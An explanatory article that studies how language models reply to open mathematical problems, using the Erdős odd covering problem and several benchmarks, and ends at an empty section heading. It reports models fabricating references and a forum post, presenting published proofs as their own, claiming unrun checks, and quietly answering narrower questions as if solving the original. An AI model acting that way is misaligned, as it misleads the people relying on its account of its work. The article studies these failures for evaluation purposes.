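# How language models respond to open and unsolved problems

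## What a model can do with a question nobody has answered

An open problem is a clearly stated question that the literature has not answered by a given date. Mathematicians have long collected such questions in workshop reports, survey articles and websites such as Erdős Problems, a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These lists are not always updated when somebody solves a problem. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 records of research problems from 62 collections. They marked about half as open, which means only that the source described them as open on a certain date, and left 46 percent unassessed. Whether a question is still unanswered must be checked separately.

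A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models of that period often gave a definite final answer to an unanswerable question even when the trace expressed doubt. Anyone studying how models respond to open problems therefore has to state whether they examined the trace or the final answer.

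### Grading without an answer key

Most tests of mathematical ability compare a response with an answer the question's author already knows. An open problem has no known answer to compare with. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *RESEARCHMATH-14K* when they assembled 14,056 research-level problems, most of them open, as training material for models. Correct solutions were mostly unavailable or hard to collect on that scale, so they could not filter the responses by correctness. Instead, they filtered by behaviour, discarding responses that made no attempt or cited papers that appeared not to exist.

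A correct final answer would be weak evidence that a model had solved an open problem, because many open problems ask for a yes or a no, which a model can guess. The mathematics lies in the proof. Yao and colleagues accept only a proof written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer program check every step. This is a strict test of a finished solution, but a serious attempt that falls short and a refusal to begin both fail it, so telling them apart requires examining what the response contains.

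### The odd covering problem

A single problem can show the possible responses side by side. It concerns residue classes. The class 1 mod 4 consists of the integers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, namely 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, together with the negative ones; 4 is its modulus. A covering system is a finite collection of such classes, with every modulus greater than 1, that between them contain every integer. Here is a small one:

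0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6, 7 mod 12

All five moduli divide 12, so the pattern repeats every twelve integers and checking 0 to 11 is enough. The first class covers the even numbers. The second adds 3 and 9, the third adds 1 and 5, the fourth adds 11, and the last adds 7.

The five moduli are distinct, but four of them are even. Erdős asked whether a covering system can have moduli that are distinct and all odd (number 7 on the Erdős Problems site). The Erdős–Selfridge conjecture says that no such system exists. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample, and *Minimum modulus problem for covering subsets of the integers* (Filaseta, Kalogirou and Klein, 30 November 2026) describes the problem as still open. *On the moduli of distinct covering systems* (Dai, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proves that if an odd covering system exists, the least common multiple of its moduli must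 be divisible by 45 and at least one modulus must be 9 or smaller.

A narrower version has an answer. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 15 is square-free but 9 and 45 are not. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2021), in *The Erdős–Selfridge problem with square-free moduli*, proved that a covering system with distinct square-free moduli must include an even one. The new theorem of Dai and colleagues gives a second proof, because if 9 divides the least common multiple of the moduli, it also divides one of the moduli, which is therefore not square-free.

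### The possible responses

Suppose someone gives a model the odd covering problem and asks for a solution. The replies below are invented examples, not model outputs. The mathematics is correct except for deliberate errors.

A full attempt tries to settle the question as posed. A natural way to start is by counting. Let N be the least common multiple of the moduli, so that the pattern repeats every N integers. A class with modulus n contains exactly N/n of any N consecutive integers, so the fractions 1/n must add up to at least 1 for the classes to cover all N. The moduli are different divisors of N, so the reciprocals of all the divisors of N above 1 must also add up to at least 1. The smallest odd number that meets this condition is 945, for which the sum is 975/945, so an odd covering system needs an N of at least 945.

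The argument stalls there. A sum above 1 is necessary but far from sufficient, because classes overlap. Any class with modulus 3 shares integers with any class with modulus 5, whatever the remainders. If a model gets this far, looks for a way to control the overlaps and reports that it found none, it has still made a full attempt, because the term describes what the model tried to do, not whether it succeeded.

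Such an attempt may leave a partial result, something proved that bears on the problem without settling it, and that the response presents as partial. The bound of 945 is a modest example. *Kernel-Checked Exclusions for the Erdős-Selfridge Odd Covering Problem* (2026) treats it as folklore and raises the bound to above 10,000 with a computer-checked proof. It also labels its result very well, adding that "nothing in this development approaches the question itself". The theorems of Dai and colleagues are partial results too, and much deeper ones, so partial results can range from an exercise to a research paper.

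Son and colleagues, who drew up most of these categories after reading 100 reasoning traces by hand, call a response a non-attempt if it declares the problem open, refuses, or surveys known results instead of working on the problem. Asked about odd coverings, a model might declare that this is a famous unsolved problem and stop, or refuse by saying that a problem of this difficulty is beyond it. It might also give a survey, writing that Erdős introduced covering systems in 1950, that Balister and colleagues settled the square-free case, and that the general case is open. A reference listing is a barer form of survey that only names related papers and results. Either can help someone who wants to know the state of the field, provided the papers exist. Sometimes they don't, and a citation to a nonexistent paper, book or page is called a fabricated reference.

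A response can accurately begin with "this is an open problem" and still be a full attempt at solving it, for example if it then spends ten pages on a counting argument and its repair.

It used to be easy to decide whether a model should attempt an open problem, but it no longer is. In recent months, AI systems or people relying heavily on them have resolved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, as djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than fifty years, after its users told it not to give up, according to Howlett (2026) in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. "Nobody has solved this" would have been a true reply to that prompt, but the wrong one. AI systems still rarely settle hard problems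 chosen in advance. When Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each, the best system settled 3 percent and the other four settled none.

An altered question is harder to notice than a refusal. The model answers a narrower, weaker or misread version of the problem as if it were the original. Two versions of the odd covering problem lend themselves to this:

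- The model adds the word "square-free" somewhere in the middle of the argument, gives the proof of Balister and colleagues, and concludes that no odd covering system exists.
- The model drops the word "distinct" and offers 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3 and 2 mod 3, which do cover every integer with odd moduli, and concludes that an odd covering system exists.

The two replies contradict each other, but neither contains a mathematical error before its last line. Nobody would be fooled by the second, but similar replies can be harder to spot. Dai and colleagues mention known odd coverings in which the modulus 9 occurs three times and all the other moduli are distinct. A reader who tested such a system by computer would find every integer covered, and could easily miss the repeated 9 in a long list. Son and colleagues counted substitutions of this kind together with refusals and surveys, because in all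 of them the model doesn't work on the original problem. But substitutions are more likely than refusals to mislead the person asking, because they look like solutions.

The same pages of proof would be an honest response if the model had written, "I can prove this for square-free moduli; the general case remains open." That response would be a partial result if the model had worked out the proof itself, and part of a survey if it had only reported the theorem.

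A false claim of resolution is a statement that a problem is solved when the argument given does not solve it. For example, a model might argue that no odd covering system exists because the sum of the reciprocals of distinct odd numbers greater than 1 can never reach 1, so the classes can never cover every integer. The premise about reciprocals is wrong, since the fifteen divisors of 945 greater than 1 are all odd and their reciprocals sum to slightly more than 1. The conclusion agrees with the conjecture and may well be true, but the claim to have proved it is false. Anyone can find this error with a pocket calculator, but finding one in thirty pages of specialist argument takes experts, proof-checking software or a second model acting as judge, each with its own weaknesses.

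A response that alters the question and ends by announcing success also meets this definition, so one response can earn both labels. The labels describe different faults. The square-free reply gives a sound proof of something else, whereas the proof in the reply about sparse odd numbers is broken. Both faults are kinds of overclaim, in which a response claims more completeness, generality or checking than its argument supports. A model that correctly derives the bound of 945 but says it verified the result by computer, when it ran no program, has overclaimed without pretending to solve anything.

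Finally, a model may find that the question has already been answered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 397, one of several for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs in January 2026. The problem turned out to have appeared on the 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. Finding an existing solution is useful, but the model overclaims if it presents that solution as its own. Models often find existing solutions when they can search the web. On 40 recently solved problems, the AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested proved at most 7 without outside sources and up to 27 with live web access, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

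For the odd covering problem, a reply of this kind would have to name a paper that settles it. Specialists knew of none at the end of November 2026, so the first thing to check would be whether the paper exists. If somebody asks about square-free moduli, thinking that case is still open, the theorem of Balister and colleagues is the right reply. Giving the same theorem to somebody who asked about all odd moduli would be answering a different question.

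### Open, unanswerable and merely unknown

Research on when a model should abstain often groups open problems with other kinds of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sort questions by the reason for abstaining. Their categories include questions with no documented, commonly accepted answer, questions that rest on a false premise, and questions that lack details the answer depends on. They treat abstention as the desired response to all of these, and define it broadly enough to include "I don't know", an expression of doubt, and a partial answer. By that standard, a one-line refusal and a ten-page partial result on odd coverings both count as abstention. This is a reasonable way to measure whether models bluff, but it does little to show whether they try to make progress on an open problem.

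Some questions have no answer, however good the mathematician. One example is "A covering system has the moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Which of its classes contains the number 7?" The answer depends on the remainders, which the question leaves out, so the right response is to ask for them. In the system given earlier, 7 is in the class with modulus 12, but shifting every class up by one puts 7 in the classes with moduli 2 and 3 instead. Another example is "A covering system with distinct moduli has one million as its least modulus. How many classes must it have?" The right response is to say that no such system exists, since Dai and colleagues have shown that the least modulus is always below 14,000 when the moduli are distinct. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses competition problems made unanswerable in five ways, which include deleting key information, adding unrealistic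 conditions and removing the question itself.

The border between open and unanswerable questions can move. Erdős asked in 1950 whether the least modulus can be arbitrarily large, and mathematicians had no answer until 2015. Until then, nobody could have said whether the premise about one million was false.

Other questions have been answered, but the model doesn't know the answer. For example, the largest least modulus achieved in a distinct covering system by 2014 was 42, a record held by Owens. A model that lacks this fact should look it up or admit that it does not know, and it would be wrong to call the question open.

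Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, base a test on a similar distinction. They call it data uncertainty when a question is ambiguous or lacks information, and model uncertainty when it has a unique answer that the model cannot reach without help. An open problem fits the second description, except that nobody else can supply the answer either. Models do not reliably distinguish the two. On mathematical reasoning tasks, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 84.8 out of 100 at recognising its own limits. The reasoning version scored 0.0, although it answered slightly more of the questions correctly. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect that a solution exists, so it attributes its failures to the question. Such a model would give another wrong reply to the odd covering problem by calling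 it ambiguous, even though every term in it has an exact definition.

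## Choosing the questions and checking that they are open

Before grading replies to an open problem, someone has to find the problem, write it out so that it makes sense on its own, and check that it is still open. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a fault in the model. If a definition is lost in copying, the model has to guess it and may answer a different question. If somebody solved the problem in 1961 but a list of open problems still includes it, the best reply is to name the 1961 paper.

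### From 1,233 documents to 14,056 problems

Son and colleagues gathered open questions on a large scale for their training collection, ResearchMath-14K. They started with 524 papers whose titles or abstracts mention open problems, 161 web pages, and 548 workshop problem sheets and curated lists. An AI agent called the extractor, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read one document at a time. It skipped papers that mention open problems only in passing, copied each open question word for word, and drafted a version that a reader could understand without the document. The median document yielded ten questions, and the maximum was 358.

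Many of the extracted questions were useless on their own. One was, in full, "Suppose dist(α(t), β(t)) → 0 as t → −∞", which is an assumption, not a question. A second agent, the refiner, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, went back to the paper to find what was missing. In the paper, α and β are geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space. The distance between them approaches zero in one direction, and the question is whether it must go to infinity in the other.

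The refiner made the average statement four times as long. GPT-5.5 judged a sample of 500 and classed 94 percent of the refined statements as self-contained, up from 67 percent of the extracted ones. One failure was a question about random graphs that still depended on a recursive procedure defined only in the source. A model that invents its own version of the procedure will answer a different question, but the error is due to the incomplete statement in the dataset.

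The refiner also had to check whether each problem was still open. Son and colleagues say that it searched up to ten later papers that cite or extend the source, looking for missing background and for a solution. This search can easily miss a solution by someone who had never heard of the problem. It is also hard to reproduce, because their published refiner prompt covers only the rewriting and has no instruction to look for a solution.

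The two agents produced 20,835 problems. Different lists often include the same problem with slightly different wording, so Son and colleagues measured how similar the texts were and removed near duplicates. Of the remaining 14,056 problems, 59 percent are labeled "open", 18 percent "unknown", 15 percent "partially solved" and 8 percent "solved".

Four doctoral students in mathematics then reviewed a sample. In 83 percent of their 138 reviews they gave top marks for every aspect of clarity, but nobody asked them to check whether the problems were open. One reviewer still noticed that a question about negatively curved spaces used a strict condition ("less than") where the reviewer thought a weak one ("at most") belonged. Whether the question already has an answer depends on which is meant.

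A few wrong labels matter much more in a test than in a training collection, where they probably do little harm because the aim is to give models hard problems to work on.

### Smaller collections built for testing

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, looked for questions that people had wanted answered. They began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept only the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted enough views and votes. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, judged the question and answer together. They kept a question if o4-mini found it clear, objective and solvable in principle, and estimated at most a 40 percent chance that GPT-4o was right and at most a 70 percent chance that an expert could solve it. Human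 reviewers chose 500 of the remaining 7,685 questions.

The absence of an answer on a website is weak evidence that a question is open. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may be unsolved only because few people tried, and they use votes and views to reduce this problem. Their collection ranges well beyond mathematics. For example, people on the science fiction site ask for the title of a book whose plot they only partly remember. Such questions already have answers, which are best found by searching. The filter also tilts the collection towards questions that GPT-4o found difficult in 2025, which are not necessarily difficult in general.

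Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the 82 questions in *OpenProblemBench* from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. They read the source papers and later work, and kept a question if they found no complete solution. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the newest comes from work first posted in 2025. Solutions to recent technical questions are easier to miss, because a paper that answers one might have only a dozen readers, while a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would make headlines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their searches may have missed solutions, and recommend that future versions state a cutoff date for the search.

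They also preferred problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check. In mathematics this favoured broad and famous conjectures, whereas many of the physics questions involve extending a specific construction. A model that does better on the physics half than on the mathematics half is therefore not necessarily better at physics. Each problem comes with a summary of progress so far and a list of references, which helps a model to start work but also reveals that the problem is open, so the test cannot show whether the model would have known this without being told.

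Two other collections, FrontierMath: Open Problems (from the research group Epoch AI) and HorizonMath (113 mostly unsolved problems), accept only answers that a computer program can check. In HorizonMath, as Li and colleagues describe it, an answer is a mathematical object or a formula, and the program tests whether it meets the stated conditions or gives the right numbers. This avoids arguments about grading, but it limits which questions a study can ask. For example, if an odd covering system exists, a model could submit the list of classes and a program could check it. If the Erdős–Selfridge conjecture is true, no such system exists, and the only possible solution is a proof.

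Yao and colleagues were the most cautious about assigning a status. OpenFrontiers marks problems from old workshop lists as "unassessed" by default, because the lists don't show whether a problem is still open. Of its 5,591 unassessed records, 3,465 come from lists of the American Institute of Mathematics. Son and colleagues drew on similar workshop sheets but left only 18 percent of their problems as "unknown", because they had an agent search and decide each problem's status. The unassessed share in OpenFrontiers is higher, at 46 percent, because Yao and colleagues were more open about what nobody has checked, not because the collection is less reliable.

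Yao and colleagues did check the problems for a separate benchmark of 200, which contains 110 problems resolved in 2026 and 90 that are still open. When they reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, they changed the status of four and removed two. The four had been open when the list was drawn up but were resolved in 2026. One of them was whether the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + 1/4⁵ + … is irrational. Of the two they removed, one already had an answer in the literature, and the other had a claimed solution that someone had refuted.

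### What a wrong label does to the results

Suppose a study labels a problem as open, but a solution is sitting in a journal. The error affects each kind of reply differently:

| The model's reply | What the study records | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has solved this." | A correct statement of status | A false statement |
| A list of papers, one of which solves the problem | A non-attempt | The right answer |
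| The published proof, without its source | A new solution | A reproduction |

The opposite mistake is to label a problem as solved because of a proof that later turns out to be wrong. A model that correctly calls the problem open then loses a mark.

Models solve so few of the hard problems chosen in advance that even a handful of solved problems mislabeled as open can outweigh the real results. The best system in *FrontierMath Erdős* solved two problems, or 3 percent. On a list of that length, a model could get the same score from memory if two of the problems had already been solved in forgotten papers.

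Nobody seems to have directly measured how many "open" labels are wrong. The best evidence comes from the Erdős Problems site, where wrong labels led to a public embarrassment.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too straightforward to be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r members. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members of such a set must make up a non-vanishing share of all integers. Erdős and a co-author had posed it in a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 citations, so finding a published solution by hand would have been very slow. Sawhney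 gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page, and it found one on the first try.

Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They ran GPT-5 on every problem that the site listed as open, each time giving it a link or a screenshot and telling it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They later described the results in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. Working with GPT-5, they also corrected a misprint in one problem and developed an idea for another, number 848. They settled that problem, a new result, by combining the idea with suggestions from people on the site's forum.

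In a post on X, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, credited GPT-5 with having "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil also reported progress on eleven others and said the problems had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers made similar claims. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős site, objected immediately. He explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post was taken down, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

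"Found solutions" was accurate in the sense in which one finds a book in a library. The words "previously unsolved" made the announcement false.

Sawhney and Sellke's account came out on 20 November in a collection whose co-authors include Weil. They give the label "open" a little more weight than Bloom did, writing that in practice it roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. They also show why such searches fail. Sawhney had earlier found a solution to problem 490 in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". The 1984 paper that settles problem 515, which concerns integrals along a path that runs off to infinity, proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. A search through papers that cite the original source would probably miss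 it. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, overlooked the remark.

GPT-5's replies mostly listed references, which a study of attempts would count as failures to engage. But for these ten problems a reference was a complete answer, and an original proof would have been wasted effort. The people who made the false claim had not distinguished between a problem being labelled open and actually being open.

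By early 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 of the site's 1,179 problems into the "solved" column. Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search, so dozens of problems must have been listed as open when they had already been solved.

### How much a failed search is worth

After the episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to note on the site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. This is a good practice because it takes little effort and anyone can repeat the search. But a model can fail to find a paper even when it has evidently learned the paper's contents.

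Bubeck and colleagues include an example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had been curious for years about a question on error-correcting codes. They wanted to know how many parity checks are needed to rule out every clique on n points. Each parity check rules out every graph that shares an odd number of edges with some fixed graph, and a clique here is a graph in which a group of two or more points are all joined to one another, with no other edges. About n checks chosen at random are enough. GPT-5 first answered that about n were also necessary, and defended this with several faulty arguments and an invented forum post in which one of the two researchers had supposedly asked the question and received that answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a construction that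 needs no more than that, which settled the question.

Their excitement did not last, because the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result, with the same proof, nearly three years before GPT-5 produced it. People who already knew of Alon's paper later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question without hinting at the paper, and the model's answer named it.

If this question had been part of a test, GPT-5 would have received credit for a new theorem. It gave the published argument without its source when asked for a proof, but gave the source when asked for information. Anyone building a test could therefore ask a model about each problem in two separate conversations, once as a problem to solve and once as a literature query. This would not catch every problem that has already been solved, but it takes very little effort.

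First Proof, a challenge held in early 2026, gave contestants about a week to solve ten problems. The organisers tried to avoid having to search the literature for existing solutions. Eleven mathematicians took the problems from proofs that they had completed but not yet published, and the problems were tested on language models beforehand. Even so, somebody soon found a partial proof of one problem in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's personal website. Hairer had set the problem and forgotten that the proof was there. This design lets organisers be unusually sure that the solutions are not already public, but few mathematicians have suitable unpublished results, and each problem is useful only until its solution is released.

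### Solutions that appear after training

A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If somebody solves a problem after that date, a model without web access will still call it open. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2025 would call the question about the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … open, although it was solved in 2026. That reply is out of date, but it isn't a bluff or a memory error. A better reply would be "I know of no solution as of my training data", which is true even if the problem has since been solved.

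Datasets go out of date in the same way. Yao and colleagues took the snapshot of their collection on 10 October 2026, so it cannot reflect later proofs. To interpret a reply of "this is open", a reader needs to know when somebody last checked the problem's status, when the model's training data ends, when the test took place, and whether the model could search the web. Without these dates, the reader cannot tell an outdated model from one that calls every hard problem open.

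Recent solutions are also useful for testing models, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when it was trained. For 76 of the 110 resolved problems in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, the solution appeared after June 2026. Checking dates is not enough, however, because for 55 of the 110 problems the published materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues argue that a model from the same line as that system has in effect already seen the solution, so they exclude such problems for that model.

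### Control questions

A test made up only of open problems cannot show whether a model recognises them, since a model that labels every hard question "open" would get a perfect score. The test also needs solved problems of similar difficulty. Suppose a model labels 80 out of 100 open problems "open". If it also labels 75 out of 100 solved problems "open", that label is right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. If it mislabels just 5 of the solved problems, the label is right 94 percent of the time, although the model's score on the open problems is the same.

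Solved problems that match open ones in difficulty are hard to find, and competition problems are too easy. Son and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare problems in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. ResearchMath-14K rated roughly 400 points above four existing collections, including one of competition problems from 2024 to 2026. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91 percent.

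The 8 percent of ResearchMath-14K labeled "solved" would be a better choice, because these problems come from the same kinds of source as the rest and were rewritten by the same agents. Nie and colleagues set aside 30 questions that passed the same filters as the rest of UQ but have known answers, though they used them to develop their grading methods. The resolved problems of Yao and colleagues are attractive because all were open at the start of 2026. But the first problems to be solved were presumably easier than those still open, so even this match is imperfect.

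*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers another source of controls. It is a separate project from ResearchMath-14K, though the teams overlap. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, including 340 at graduate or research level, all with known answers. No model in the main comparison solved more than about 30 percent of these 340, and every model failed on 124 of them. A model may be unable to distinguish such a problem from an open one, but it should reply that it could not solve the problem, not that nobody has.

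A test also needs questions that have no answer because something is wrong with them. Consider three questions about covering systems:

- Is there a covering system whose moduli are distinct and odd?
- Is there one whose moduli are distinct, odd and square-free?
- A covering system has the moduli 3, 5 and 7. Which of its classes contains the number 2?

The first question is open. Balister and colleagues proved that the answer to the second is no. The third makes no sense because no such system exists, since 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 is less than 1. The questions look alike, and a model that replied "this is an open problem" to all three would be right only about the first.

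Soohak includes 99 flawed questions, which it calls the Refusal subset. The organisers had rejected them as submissions because they contained a contradiction, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer. Many similar tests are made by deliberately breaking sound questions. Soohak's flawed questions are likely to be more natural, because people submitted them as real problems. To get credit, a model has to point out the flaw. It fails if it gives a definite answer or refuses without discussing what is wrong with the question, so it cannot do well by declining everything.

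The models in the study, most of them from late 2025, did badly. Son, Kim and colleagues put each question to each model three times. The best model, the Chinese GLM-5, found the flaw in 49 percent of its attempts, compared with 43 percent for GPT-5, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than 3 percent for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The last result is surprising because these questions really were flawed, and Ren and colleagues suspected that the same model attributed its own failures to flaws in the question.

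GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in 74 percent of the questions, compared with an average of 49 percent per attempt. It often found a flaw in one attempt and missed it in another, so a single attempt per question is not enough to show which flaws a model can find.

More computation did not help the model catch flawed questions either. Son, Kim and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at a higher reasoning effort and with a budget five times as large. The share of research-level problems that it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 19 to 30 percent, but the share of flawed questions that it caught at least once fell from 61 to 56 percent. A study that used only solved problems as controls would have shown only the improvement.

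## Recording refusals, literature surveys and early stopping

After choosing the questions, researchers have to decide which replies count as attempts. Son and colleagues encountered this problem after training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on replies to the problems in ResearchMath-14K without first removing the bad ones. The model repeated itself, often made no attempt at a problem, and scored close to zero on nearly every test. To find out why, they read 100 randomly chosen replies, including the reasoning traces.

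In 25 of the 100 replies, the model did not try to solve the problem. In 21 of these, it listed related references and gave "open" as its answer. In the other four, it decided the problem was open, narrowed the conditions, and then either solved the narrower version or just listed references.

Those four replies are hard to classify. Son and colleagues do not describe how they ended, and a model that openly narrows a question has not strictly altered it, so anywhere from none to all four could have altered the question. Counting all four as non-attempts suits training data but could be unfair to the model in a test of honesty.

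### What a sample of 100 can show

A count of 25 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 34 percent, and a count of 4 with about 2 to 10 percent (95 percent confidence intervals). Reference listing was clearly more common than narrowing the question, but the exact rates are uncertain.

The ranges account only for sampling error. Two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the replies, but Son and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 came from each. If each wrote 50, both may have declined a quarter of the time, or one may have declined half the time and the other never. The prompt contained only "Solve the following problem" and the problem. Stronger models or a more demanding prompt could give a very different rate.

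The 25 percent is a share of replies, not of problems. The models might always decline a quarter of the problems, such as the famous ones, in which case asking again is useless. Or they might decline any given problem a quarter of the time, more or less at random. Then anyone who gets a non-attempt can ask again, and the chance of two in a row is only about 6 percent. The 100 traces are scattered over 14,056 problems, so they can't show which explanation is right, but Son and colleagues collected about 16 replies per problem, and data of that kind could.

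### Reading, counting phrases and asking a judge

Reading replies by hand is the most reliable way to label them, because a reader can see whether an attempt follows the words "this is an open problem". But the full collection has 220,000 replies, which is too many to read by hand.

Phrase counting is the alternative that takes the least work. Son and colleagues read dozens of traces, noted recurring phrases, and sorted them into lists. The "abandon" list is meant to catch a model giving up, the "assume" list claims made without justification, and the "cite" list mentions of papers, books and websites. A program converts each trace to lower case, searches for the exact phrases, and reports the share of traces with at least one match. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same number. But the program ignores context, as Son and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the counts as surface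 features of a trace and say that counting alone cannot establish a real failure.

An AI judge can take context into account and still get through thousands of replies. Using one on replies to 500 questions, Son and colleagues put the non-attempt rate under the plain prompt at 22 percent, which is close to the hand count. (A different prompt brought it to zero.)

The result still depends on the judge and on the wording of its instructions. For another purpose, Son and colleagues gave two judges the same 1,000 traces and the same prompt. One label, "unverifiable", covered open problems with no checkable answer and traces that committed to nothing checkable. Claude Fable 5.1 applied it to 115 of the 994 traces it returned a verdict on (12 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol applied it to 50 of 1,000 (5 percent). "Unverifiable" is not the same as "non-attempt", but the two are close enough to suggest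 that a non-attempt rate from a single judge could also depend on which judge was used.

A strict definition can also leave a category almost empty. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-5.5 to check whether a model split the problem into lemmas or subgoals that it could prove separately. GPT-5.5 saw only the first 30 percent of each trace, and generic talk of a plan did not count. It found such a split in 11 of 720 traces on ResearchMath-14K. A model that spent the first half of its trace on small cases and then stated a useful lemma would have failed this check. The later version omits the measure.

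### Testing the phrase counter

Son and colleagues ran the phrase counter on eight open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. Each model answered 90 problems from ResearchMath-14K, which makes 720 traces, and a similar number from each of four collections of questions with known answers:

| Questions | Traces with an "abandon" phrase | Traces with an "assume" phrase |
|---|---|---|
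| ResearchMath-14K (mostly open problems) | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| Leipzig Tier-4 (research level) | 27.8% | 92.5% |
| Soohak (graduate and research level) | 23.4% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Verified (difficult expert questions) | 19.6% | 93.5% |
| AIME (school competition problems) | 9.7% | 91.7% |

Son and colleagues conclude from the first row (125 and 677 of 720 traces) that "models rarely give up outright" and that their attempts nearly always rely on claims they have not derived, but neither conclusion follows from these counts.

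The open problems rank below every other collection except the school competition in the "abandon" column. This is odd, because if the column measured giving up, the problems that nobody has solved should rank at or near the top.

The likely reason is that none of the thirteen phrases on the list contains the word "open", "unsolved" or "unknown". The phrases include "i'm stuck", "dead end", "cannot solve", "too complex", "time constraints" and "educated guess". A model that is stuck on a Leipzig question, which has a short definite answer, may well write that it will make an educated guess, and the counter will catch this. But a model given an open problem can more easily write that the problem is open, which the counter will miss.

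Some invented sentences about the odd covering problem show how the two lists behave:

| Sentence in a trace | "abandon" | "assume" | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a well-known open problem; see the survey below." | no match | match | Declining |
| "I'm stuck, so here is an educated guess." | match | no match | Giving up |
| "Counting alone is a dead end, so I will bound the overlaps." | match | no match | Trying a new approach |
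| "By the sum over divisors, N must be at least 945." | no match | match | Stating a bound it has derived |

The first row matters most. The most common non-attempt in the hand review was a list of references with the verdict "open". Such a reply can match nothing on the "abandon" list and is then quite likely to match the "assume" list, which contains "well-known" and "it is known". A reply that never attempted the problem can therefore appear in the statistics as an attempt that took shortcuts.

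Other matches have nothing to do with the model's behavior. In a question about differential equations, "given the time-dependent potential" contains "given the time", which is on the "abandon" list. The "assume" list includes "must be", "should be" and "clearly", and it would be hard to write several pages of mathematics without any of them. That explains why the "assume" rate is above 90 percent everywhere. Because the rate barely differs between school competition problems and research problems, it is of little use for studying how models treat open problems.

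So "models rarely give up outright" holds only in the narrow sense that five out of six traces contained none of thirteen phrases about being stuck. The hand review found non-attempts in a quarter of its traces, mostly of a kind that the phrase list does not cover. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they mostly measure different things and come from different sets of models, with only one Qwen model in both. The true non-attempt rate of the eight models could be well above or well below the 17 percent of traces that used a listed phrase.

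Adding "open problem" to the phrase list would help, but it would also catch full attempts that begin with those words. Shorter phrases are worse because "open" is also a technical term in mathematics. For example, "the image of the disc remains open" is about topology. Phrase lists are more useful for selecting traces for a person or an AI judge to read.

### Agents that quit within minutes

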